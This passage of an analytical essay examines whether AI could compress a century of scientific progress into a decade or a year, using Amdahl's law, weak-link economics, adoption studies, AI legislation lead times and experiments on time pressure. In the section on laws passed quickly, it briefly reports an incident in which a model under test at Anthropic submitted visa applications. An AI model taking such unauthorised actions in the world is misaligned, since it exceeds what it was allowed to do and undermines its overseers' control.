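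Amodei's two claims can both be true only if long chains of experiments are fairly rare. If each experiment takes two months, six fit end to end in a year and sixty in a decade. He is right to doubt that a century of progress could fit in one year if that progress includes any essential chain of seven or more experiments. A thousand years of progress could fit in ten only if no essential chain is longer than sixty. If chains grew in proportion to progress, ten times the progress would turn a chain of seven into a chain of seventy, and one of his claims would be false. He has reason to think they grow more slowly, because many of the major discoveries in biology, and perhaps most, do not depend on one another. Better tools could also shorten each experiment during the decade.

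A thousand teams could sometimes shorten a chain of five experiments by guessing ahead. If every experiment had five possible results, and each result pointed to a known next experiment, the teams could run all 781 possible experiments (1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625) at once and have their answer in two months. With ten possible results, they would need 11,111 experiments. Usually, nobody can list the possible results in advance.

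In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, uses this limit to challenge the standard growth models, which assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the means of using it in parallel.

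If these tools improve as fast as research effort grows, the standard models still hold. If they improve more slowly, Trammell finds that runaway growth arrives later or never. He adds that nobody has measured how fast the tools improve. The objection is strongest against a century of technological change in a year. On the previous section's growth model, that requires research effort to jump more than a thousandfold at once, before anyone has had time to build better tools for coordinating it.

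### What intelligence cannot buy

Amodei lists five factors that limit how much extra intelligence helps. The outside world moves at its own speed; cells take days to grow and animal experiments take months. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better computer could predict them only slightly further ahead. People impose constraints through laws, habits and fears, which have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. The laws of physics also set limits, for example on how densely engineers can pack transistors onto a chip.

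Most of these limits are easier to loosen over ten years than over one. AI systems could design a bigger particle accelerator, find ways to use cells in a dish for experiments that now require live animals, or help reform clinical trials. But people would have to build the accelerator, and regulators would have to agree to the reforms, before either saved any time.

The tenfold estimate rests on Amodei's experience as a biologist. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing or a better microscope, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, and often years later than they could have. He concludes that talent has been scarcer than laboratory time. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to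 realise that they could use it to edit genes.

This is good evidence that more talent would have helped in the past. It is weaker evidence for a lasting tenfold speed-up, because laboratory time could become the scarce resource once talent was plentiful. The examples are also all successes, whereas some ideas that scientists neglected for 25 years would have led nowhere.

### Nine months for a vaccine

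Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 in nine months, which Amodei cites as proof that medicine can move much faster than usual. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and nearly all the remaining time went to testing and manufacturing.

Some of the usual delays shrank because companies took steps at the same time that they normally take one after another. Pfizer and BioNTech ran the stages of their trial under a single plan, and manufacturers made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The wait for evidence shrank because the trials were large. The final analysis of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine counted 170 infections among about 43,000 volunteers, and twice as many volunteers would have produced those infections in roughly half the time. It also helped that the vaccine was strong, since a weak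 one would have needed many more cases to give a clear answer. Of the 170 people infected, 162 had received the placebo. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so better drugs would get faster trials.

More volunteers would not have shortened other delays. The two Pfizer doses were three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted two months of safety data after the second dose for at least half of the participants. Together, these requirements took almost three months. Amodei thinks approval should arguably have taken about two months, which would have meant accepting less evidence on safety.

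Nine months is very fast for developing a vaccine, but on the hundredfold calendar it equals 75 years of progress, and even two months would equal almost 17. Amodei assumes that future drugs might take about a year each from start to finish and need a few attempts. A decade leaves time for those attempts, but in a single year every drug would have to work the first time.

### The part that does not speed up

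*Amdahl's law*, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the total speed-up of a job when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that can speed up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If 10% of the time cannot be shortened, p is 0.9. Making the rest a hundred times as fast then gives an overall speedup of 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2. The overall speedup stays below 10 however large s is.

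| Share of the time that cannot speed up | The rest is 10 times as fast | The rest is 100 times as fast | The rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

A drug that takes ten years to develop illustrates the difference between the two versions. If all the thinking became instantaneous and one year of testing remained, development would be ten times as fast. Making it 100 times as fast would leave 37 days for everything, including the trials.

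The law also limits the gain from speeding up a small share of the work. In an example from *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), chip engineers spend 20% of their time producing candidate designs. A tool that does this twenty times as fast makes the whole job only 1.235 times as fast.

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) reviews reported speed-ups in biomedical research. It estimates that the AI of 2025 could make research about twice as fast, and that future AI could speed up mental work by as much as 100 times and laboratory work by as much as 25. If a project divided its time equally between the two, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of 40 times. If 10% of the project's time went on waiting that could not be shortened, the speed-up would be only about 8 times. So even the most optimistic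 estimates give a tenfold speed-up only when such waiting is rare, and they never give a hundredfold one.

Some of the reported laboratory gains are also gains in throughput. One automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as many as a person could have run by hand. But it handled 16 samples at a time. If it ran day and night with every place full, each batch took about four and a half hours, which is no quicker than the half day a chemist would need for one experiment. A materials laboratory did shorten the wait itself, by heating a powder until it fused in ten minutes instead of two to six hours.

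Amdahl's law assumes that steps happen one after another and that the split between fast and slow work stays fixed. *Between Spark and Silicon* concedes that real projects are not strictly sequential, and *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out that the split does change in modern computers, because designers keep changing which work runs on which hardware. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) discusses Amdahl's law alongside John Gustafson's 1988 observation that people with more computing power tend to take on more work in the same time instead of finishing the same work sooner. A thousand years of biology in a decade would be the kind of gain Gustafson described, but a century of progress in a year would require finishing the same work sooner, which Amdahl's law limits.

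### Weak links in the economy

Economists have a more general version of Amdahl's law, in which tasks are *weak links*, meaning that a shortage of one limits the value of all the others. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, points out that people today have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. Jones explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers calculate very fast, but someone still has to decide which calculations are worth doing.

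How much the weak links limit output depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At 0, more of one task cannot make up for less of another at all. At 0.5, the weak-link formula becomes exactly Amdahl's law if people keep dividing their time as before. With 10% of tasks left to people and everything else free and instantaneous, output would rise 10-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 but only about 2.2-fold at 0.25. Both limits would be ten times as high if everyone whose work had been automated moved to the remaining tasks and the work could be shared among them. Moving people would help with a shortage of nurses, but it would not shorten the three-week wait between two doses of a vaccine.

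*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) tests the idea against American history. It estimates that if machines had been confined to the tasks they were doing in 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. Machines improved quickly at their old tasks, but most of the benefit came from giving them new ones.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated future economic growth, with numbers they describe as preliminary. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth speeds up for decades but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth becomes explosive around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links.

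American growth of about 2% a year multiplies income roughly sevenfold in a century. Fitting that into ten years would take growth of 22% a year, and fitting it into one would require the economy to grow sevenfold in twelve months. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical review, reports that the fastest scenario from Jones and Tonetti reaches 13% a year by 2040. The reviewer, an investor, expects at least 30%. Growth of 30% a year would be enough to fit a century's growth into a decade, but far too little to fit it into a year.

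In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of this gap to how seriously the two camps take weak links. But the investor differs from Jones and Tonetti mainly in expecting automation sooner. Someone can fully accept their formula and still predict a fast decade if they believe that AI and robots will soon be able to do nearly every task. Current research agents still need people to choose the questions, which suggests that the last tasks may take a while to automate.

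### Inventing and adopting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object that an invention changes little until people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they describe four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individuals and firms decide to adopt the products, and use spreads through society (diffusion), often after firms have reorganised and laws have changed. Each stage has its own maximum speed, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

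Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the gains hardly appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little. The large savings came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant training and managing workers differently.

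Early figures on AI seem to fit this pattern, despite its rapid adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were already using generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that a company can release a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight without changing how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

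Slow adoption would not by itself refute a prediction about inventions. If laboratories produced a century's worth of drugs and machines in ten years and people took another thirty to make full use of them, the inventions would still have arrived in ten. Slow adoption is a stronger objection where inventors learn from use. A game-playing program can practise against itself and become superhuman in hours. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because they had to prove each improvement on real roads before the cars could safely drive in harder conditions and collect the data for the next one. Cotra says in a debate with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, that developers have to wait for such data and that people may not want to be the guinea pigs. Scientists also have to take up new tools, and all eight of the senior biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit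 and colleagues consulted named the time this takes as a critical bottleneck.

Harm can spread much faster. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for any organisation to adopt a technology. Jones similarly argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since damage to one link can be enough to stop the whole chain. If the diffusion objection is right, a government therefore has more time to prepare for changes in the job market than for a new weapon.

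### More code, few more releases

Software should be close to the best case for fast adoption, because programmers took up AI early and need no laboratories. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two produced. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, up to agents that work unsupervised, showed these increases:

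| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage, as it would if people still had to review the code, combine it and decide when it was ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. As a rough illustration using Amdahl's law, a 17-fold speed-up in writing code would make releases 1.3 times as frequent if writing took up about a quarter of the work. Even instantaneous writing would then make releases only 1.32 times as frequent, so further gains would have to come from speeding up the other three quarters.

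Users have so far gained even less than the release figures suggest. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces they examined, sharply in two, but total use of new apps did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

The study does not cover software that companies build for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly. The tools it describes have also kept improving. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, compared with 30% for all the tools together. Still, software development does not have to wait for cells to grow or for clinical trials, and even there a 17-fold increase in raw output led to only a 1.3-fold increase in finished products.

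### Ways around the bottlenecks

The simplest reply to all of these arguments is that Amdahl's law applies only within a single chain of work. A slow drug trial delays that drug, but not mathematics or chip design. The uneven acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect could therefore still bring a lot of progress overall, though not in technologies that depend on a slow field.

AI could also shorten the slow chains of experiments. Amodei suggests that with better-designed experiments, researchers would learn more in the first round and could focus later rounds on the key questions. If a chain of five two-month experiments were cut to three, it would take six months instead of ten.

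Simulation could replace some experiments. Amodei hopes that better cell models, animal models or simulations will predict what happens in people accurately enough to make clinical trials shorter or rarer. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left this possibility out of their estimates, which may therefore be too low. But researchers still need real experiments to confirm that a simulation is accurate. A simulation may also contain serial steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) counts physical systems among inherently serial problems, so faster chips would shorten the calculation, but adding more chips might not.

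Robots would add physical labor alongside the extra intellectual labor. In one protein-engineering project that Hebenstreit and colleagues describe, an automated system took six months, including the time spent waiting for deliveries. Its developers thought two months was achievable with better planning, and one or two weeks if the system ran continuously. The biology therefore accounted for less than half of the original six months. But someone has to build the robots first, and building a factory takes more than a few weeks.

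A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that most of Amodei's bottlenecks have no workarounds. Nobody can be confident of that, and it would be surprising if millions of expert researchers found none in ten years. But within a single year, they would have to find a workaround, build whatever it required and still do the work.

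### The decade, the year and the tenth year

The two versions differ most in how many times researchers could try something, see it fail and try again.

| One round of work | Rounds in a year | Rounds in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Protein engineering in a continuously running laboratory (two weeks) | 26 | 260 |
| Experiment from the worked example (two months) | 6 | 60 |
| Covid-19 vaccine, from first trial to approval (nine months) | 1 | 13 |
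| New drug, on Amodei's assumption (one year) | 1 | 10 |

Ten attempts at a drug are probably enough for radical change in medicine, and sixty rounds of laboratory work allow many discoveries that build on one another. A century of invention in a decade is therefore plausible if AI can do nearly all of the thinking and robots can do much of the physical work. Adopting all those inventions within the same decade is much less plausible, given how long factories took to make good use of electricity and how little of the new code has reached users.

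A century of progress in a year is plausible only for work that needs almost no physical experiments. By one count, mathematics came close to that pace in 2026. For technology as a whole to reach it, at least 99% of the original working time would have to be work that can be sped up, leaving at most a few days of each original year for work that can't. Clinical trials, construction and anything that depends on watching people over time would take too long, however many AI researchers there were.

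A hundredfold pace is most plausible late in a fast decade. With thousands of projects under way at once, the ninth or tenth year could bring a hundred years' worth of finished results, because researchers would have started the work years before. Amodei's thousand years in ten would look like this to people living through it. Such a year would overwhelm people as much as the one-year century described earlier, except that much of what arrived would already have been visible in laboratories and trials.

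## Whether human decisions can keep up

A fast decade would be difficult to govern only if it brought more hard decisions than people could handle well. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that it would, because a century of progress would raise a century's worth of challenges. This second premise of the argument needs support, since many inventions require no decision and a few require several.

### How many decisions an invention brings

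The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses asks in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) why some inventions cause legal trouble and others don't. The electric can opener saved time but required no change in the law. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) caused legal trouble because it allowed people to do something new. Infertile couples could have genetically related children, a new industry appeared, and embryos existed outside the body for the first time.

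Genetic testing raised several questions. Does a doctor have to warn a patient's relatives about an inherited disease? Can parents sue over a test that nobody ran? May employers and insurers use the results? Should prenatal screening ever be compulsory?

Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that new technology creates into four kinds. People may want a special law to ban, restrict or encourage the new activity. They may not know how an existing rule applies to it. The rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for it may have disappeared. Courts can often resolve uncertainty about an existing rule, but a special law usually takes a legislature. Bennett Moses adds that many small improvements, none of which needs a law, can together change the economy enough to require new taxes or industrial policy. A list of inventions is therefore not enough to work out how many decisions will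 be needed.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks the number is small. He argues that the general law of contract, property, crime and compensation for harm already covers most of what new technology makes possible. Fraud, for example, is illegal whatever tools the fraudster uses. In his account, people first marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws they did not need. Novels, comic books, radio and video games all caused alarm in this way. He also warns that acting too soon can do harm. Mississippi's age-verification law for social media was meant to protect children, but the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state because it could not afford to comply.

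This is a good reason not to count every invention as a decision. It applies best to harms that a court can put right afterwards. Someone who loses money to an AI-assisted fraud can sue, but no lawsuit would undo the release of an engineered virus, and the common law contributed little to the control of nuclear weapons. Judge-made law also develops slowly, one dispute at a time. In 2001 the appeals court in the American antitrust case against Microsoft ruled on conduct from about six years earlier, and observed that six years seemed like an eternity in the computer industry. With tenfold acceleration, six years would contain sixty years of progress.

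Decisions could also multiply faster than inventions, because they affect one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of merging all advanced AI development into one project, which might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but would also concentrate power. Two open questions form only one pair that could interact in this way, while ten form 45. Most pairs will not matter, but officials have to check them to find out which ones do.

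Tenfold progress might therefore bring five times as many hard decisions, or twenty. Ten is a convenient assumption in the middle, not a finding.

### A queue of unsettled questions

A simple queue shows what follows. Suppose that one major question normally arises each year and governments settle one each year. If questions start to arise ten times as fast while governments work at the old rate, nine more go unsettled every year:

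unsettled questions = (questions arising per year − questions settled per year) × years

A century of technological change raises 100 questions in total, whether it takes a decade or a year. The table shows how many remain at the end.

| Questions settled per year | Unsettled after a century in a decade | Unsettled after a century in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 99 |
| 2 | 80 | 98 |
| 5 | 50 | 95 |
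| 10 | 0 | 90 |

If governments don't speed up at all, the backlog is almost as bad when the century of change is compressed into a decade as when it is compressed into a year. If they learned to work ten times as fast, they would keep up completely over the decade, but would still end the year with 90 open questions.

Treating decisions as a queue is too pessimistic in some ways. Governments can deal with the most urgent questions first, and several bodies can work at once. Some questions stop mattering because a newer technology replaces the one that raised them. If governments settled the ten questions that mattered, leaving ninety others unsettled would do little harm. However, the study of 1970s diplomatic cables suggests that people would struggle to pick out those ten.

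In another way it is too optimistic, because real questions arrive irregularly and a legislature cannot use a quiet year to settle questions that nobody has raised. An institution that can only just keep up on average will therefore fall behind after a busy year and take a long time to recover. Even at the ordinary pace, an institution needs spare capacity to keep up reliably.

### The pacing problem

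Many legal scholars think governments are already behind. They call the mismatch between fast technology and slow law the *pacing problem*. Technology Liberation Front's *three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) quotes the writer Larry Downes's well-known statement that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally."

In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, applies the idea to AI and gives several reasons why ordinary regulation fits it badly. AI is used across many industries, so no single agency is responsible for it. Some of its risks, such as unemployment, are outside any regulator's authority. Nobody can confidently predict how AI will develop. Competing governments are also reluctant to hold back their own companies.

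Rules can also stay in force after the knowledge behind them is outdated. In 1958, when scientists thought cancer-causing substances were rare, the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon learned that perhaps half of all chemicals cause cancer in laboratory animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts enforced the law as written, and Congress did not change it until 1996.

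Bennett Moses warns against taking the idea of a race between law and technology too literally. Nobody can measure how far one is ahead of the other, and a legal system with few new statutes is not necessarily behind. It is more useful to compare lead time with warning time for a particular decision.

That comparison is difficult even without acceleration because of the Collingridge dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) explains that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, the technology is entrenched and expensive to change.

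Acceleration could close the gap between when researchers understand a technology's effects and when the technology becomes entrenched. Suppose understanding the effects takes three years and entrenchment takes ten. Governments then have seven years to act on good evidence. If the technology became entrenched ten times faster, after one year, but the research still took three, it would be entrenched two years before anyone understood its effects. The gap would probably shrink much less for office software than for weapons, because companies adopt inventions slowly.

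In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a day to say hello to another tree. In four years, he writes, AI went from barely producing a working line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take that long to pass one law. He worries that even the recent burst of political activity is "at least a year out of step" with AI.

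Amodei was promoting his company's legislative proposals, but he accepts that law is often slow for good reasons, since governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily. He also admits that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough to write good rules. A law passed then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures, and asked for binding tests only once the risks were clearer.

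His other worry is that slow institutions will hold up the benefits. American and European regulators typically take seven to eight years to bring a drug candidate through approval. He expects that if AI greatly increased the number of candidates, it would "jam or overload this system". Drug approval decisions already form a queue that anyone can count, unlike most political decisions.

### How long AI rules have taken

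Recent AI rules give a rough idea of lead times. The last column of the table shows how much technological progress would fit into each lead time if progress were ten times faster.

| Measure | Starting point | Takes effect | Lead time | Progress at tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, first bans | Proposed 21 April 2021 | 2 February 2025 | 3.8 years | 38 years |
| EU AI Act, first high-risk duties, original date | Proposed 21 April 2021 | 2 August 2026 | 5.3 years | 53 years |
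| EU AI Act, first high-risk duties, new date | Proposed 21 April 2021 | 2 December 2027 | 6.6 years | 66 years |
| California's SB 53 | Introduced 7 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 year | 10 years |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduced 5 March 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1.8 years | 18 years |
| Illinois's SB 315, yearly audits | Signed July 2026 | 2028 | at least 1.4 years | at least 14 years |
| White House accord, auditors hired | Announced 29 September 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 93 days | 2.5 years |
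| White House accord, minimum standards | Announced 29 September 2026 | 31 January 2027 | 124 days | 3.4 years |

The EU AI Act is the broadest of these laws and by far the slowest. It shows that Marchant was too pessimistic in 2019, when he expected no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time unless a disaster forced it. But it also illustrates his point about pace. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after the European Commission proposed the law, and legislators had to add specific rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations because the proposal had none.

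The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the amendment that postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it took effect about eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The same institutions had spent more than three years on the Act itself.

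American states moved faster with narrower laws. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its lead time was one year, or almost two counting from the introduction of SB 1047, a more demanding bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits. The Illinois figure in the table starts at the governor's signature, so it leaves out the time the legislature spent on the bill.

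The White House accord was the quickest, but it is not a law. The vice president presented it as a sign that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Five days later, President Trump announced a task force to oversee AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), and by mid-October it had adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

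The accord originally contained four commitments and no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies agreed on dates only on 3 December. They are to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January. Those controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

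Legal scholars call such arrangements *soft law*, standards that a government cannot directly enforce. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) recommends soft law for AI because ordinary legislation takes too long to protect people. The Federation of American Scientists compares soft law to sandcastles, which are quick to build but don't last, and statutes to skyscrapers, which last but are expensive and hard to change. It suggests testing rules as soft law before making them statutes.

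Marchant calls soft law a second-best solution. Only responsible companies comply with it, and vague promises make it hard to tell which companies those are. He suggests indirect ways to enforce it, such as insurers who refuse to cover companies that ignore a standard, or a committee of a company's own directors. The accord uses a weak form of the committee idea, since each company will only "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January.

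Even a president acting alone can take longer than planned. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an order signed in June, after a postponement, encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, which would have given officials three times as long to examine the models.

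If progress sped up by a factor of 10, a government that relied on voluntary agreements would fall a few years of progress behind on each decision, which is uncomfortable but perhaps manageable. At a factor of 100, 25 years of progress would happen in just the 93 days before the companies hire auditors.

### Twice as many papers to judge

Academic reviewing is a small example of an institution facing a surge of AI-assisted work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its two previous editions. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition had 1,665. The conference must accept or reject each paper, so it has roughly twice as many decisions to make as the year before.

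The programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee lets reviewers use AI, which can speed up reviewing, but it also limited each author to five submissions, made the submissions public under their authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work. The limit reduces the number of papers, and the video and the loss of anonymity make it riskier to submit a paper that its authors do not understand.

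The committee tried to slow submissions as well as speed up decisions. It could do so within one yearly cycle because it controls who may submit and can drop the rules next year if they fail. A legislature cannot limit each laboratory to five inventions without some of the measures that people propose for slowing AI. The surge was also only twofold, whereas a tenfold one would have brought 8,000 papers.

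### Laws passed in days

The third premise would be false if institutions could hurry whenever they had to, and sometimes they can. During a banking panic in 1933, the US Congress received an emergency banking bill, passed it and sent it to President Franklin Roosevelt in a single day, 9 March, five days after he took office. In March 2020 Congress approved about two trillion dollars of pandemic relief two weeks after the president declared a national emergency.

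AI has already prompted a fast response of this kind. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the new White House task force took its first "action" after an incident at Anthropic. According to a State Department spokesman, a model being tested had submitted visa applications. The task force was at most nine days old when it acted.

A legislature that normally needs two years but can act in two weeks speeds up about fiftyfold, far more than the tenfold decade requires. But these decisions were fast partly because nearly everyone agreed that there was an emergency. Officials had also often done much of the work beforehand. In 1933, Roosevelt's advisers used plans that the outgoing administration's Treasury staff had prepared. And politicians put almost everything else aside, which they can't do for ten crises at once.

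Deciding quickly is also risky when the decision is hard to reverse. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. Only one member of Congress voted against it. More than a decade later, presidents were still relying on the authorisation to fight groups that had not existed in 2001. Emergencies show that a government can decide quickly, but it may still decide badly or be unable to correct the decision afterwards.

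They also depend on warning signs that everyone can see. In 1933, bank depositors were queuing in the street, but a new biological technique might alarm a few specialists long before it alarmed legislators.

### Advice from AI

If AI causes the acceleration, it could also help people keep up. AI systems could summarise evidence, draft laws, predict a policy's effects and look for compromises between opposing sides. MacAskill thinks companies may quickly move to having AI do the work while people supervise it and check samples.

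He expects governments to be much slower. In the 80,000 Hours interview he mentions privacy concerns, procurement rules, and the question of whether voters would accept AI models that hold political power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that in 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best models available to the public. Leaders might also distrust good advice. They often choose human advisers for loyalty or shared ideology, and could choose AI advisers the same way.

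Wiblin asked whether Congress could sit around the clock, with members taking turns. MacAskill found the idea interesting but doubted that it would come close to what was needed, and both thought that agreeing to it would take too long. A chamber that normally sits for 1,000 hours a year could sit for 8,760, almost nine times as long, but its members would not have nine times as many waking hours. If they worked in three shifts, each would miss two thirds of the debates and have to vote on laws that others had discussed.

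The RAISE Act suggests another limit, because the legislature used only a little over three of the roughly 22 months between the bill's introduction and the date it takes effect. The governor signed it about six months later, after negotiating changes, and companies have another year to prepare. If AI had done the legislature's work instantly, the 22 months would have shrunk by about 15%.

People chose most of the delay, though, and the speed of human thought did not require it. A government that considered a question urgent could give companies three months to comply instead of twelve, particularly if AI helped them do the work. The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that institutions cannot speed up. Several plainly could, perhaps by a factor of two or three in normal politics and much more in an emergency. A hundredfold speed-up would be much harder, because it would cut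 the 22 months to less than a week.

### Robert Kennedy's twenty-four hours

The fourth premise is that people decide worse when they have too little time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supports it largely with the Cuban Missile Crisis, which would last 31 hours in the compressed decade. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the secret discussions as attorney general, later wrote that if the group had had only twenty-four hours to decide, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

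Recordings of the meetings support him. On 16 October 1962, the first day, President Kennedy expected to bomb the missile sites. Four days later he chose a naval blockade, which left the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev time to back down. An air strike on the first day could easily have led to an invasion, and the Americans did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against the invaders.

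The remark is still one participant's judgement of something that did not happen, in a memoir that shows both brothers in a good light. Waiting was also risky, because Soviet crews kept working on the missiles, and by the last weekend American intelligence believed that most or all of the medium-range ones were ready to fire. A slower decision could have been more dangerous if Khrushchev had used the time differently.

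The days gave the president's advisers more time to think about the options and to gather information, since new reconnaissance flights found further missile sites during the week. AI might speed up the thinking, but advisers would still need the flights to find the sites.

### Experiments on time pressure

Experiments can test part of the premise, though most concern decisions that take seconds or minutes. In *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?*, ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016) asked a small sample of 42 trainee doctors in Saudi Arabia to diagnose written cases, and repeatedly told a randomly chosen group that they were behind schedule. Those doctors scored 33% for accuracy, compared with 51% for the others, so they made about 37% more errors.

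Time pressure also affects highly skilled people, though less. In *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search* (2003), Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a computer to find the serious mistakes of 23 chess grandmasters. The same players made about five per thousand moves in slow games and almost seven in rapid ones, an increase of more than a third. That increase is perhaps less striking than how well they still played with only a fraction of the usual time. Years of practice had taught them to recognise good moves at a glance, but nobody has comparable practice at governing a technology that did not exist last year.

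Political decisions usually involve bargaining, which time pressure also seems to harm. Carsten De Dreu's *Time Pressure and Closing of the Mind in Negotiation* (2003) reports two experiments in which negotiators under greater time pressure relied more on stereotypes about the other side and were less likely to find agreements that benefited both sides.

It is less clear that hurried people take more risks, as Robert Kennedy believed his colleagues would have done. In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) had people choose between gambles with and without a tight time limit. The limit did not change how much risk people took when they could only gain, and it made them more cautious when they could only lose. Bombing Cuba may have appealed to the president's advisers on the first day because it was the most obvious option, not because haste made them more willing to take risks.

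### When more time does not help

Extra time does not always improve a decision. In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) also gave trainee doctors written cases, this time in Canada. They told 96 of them to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and 108 in the following year to be careful and thorough. The careful group spent 89 seconds on each case and was right 45.0% of the time, compared with 69 seconds and 44.5% for the quick group. The researchers did not assign the doctors at random, and twenty seconds is not much extra time. Still, the doctors seem to have been held back less by a lack of time than by a lack of knowledge, which reflection could not supply.

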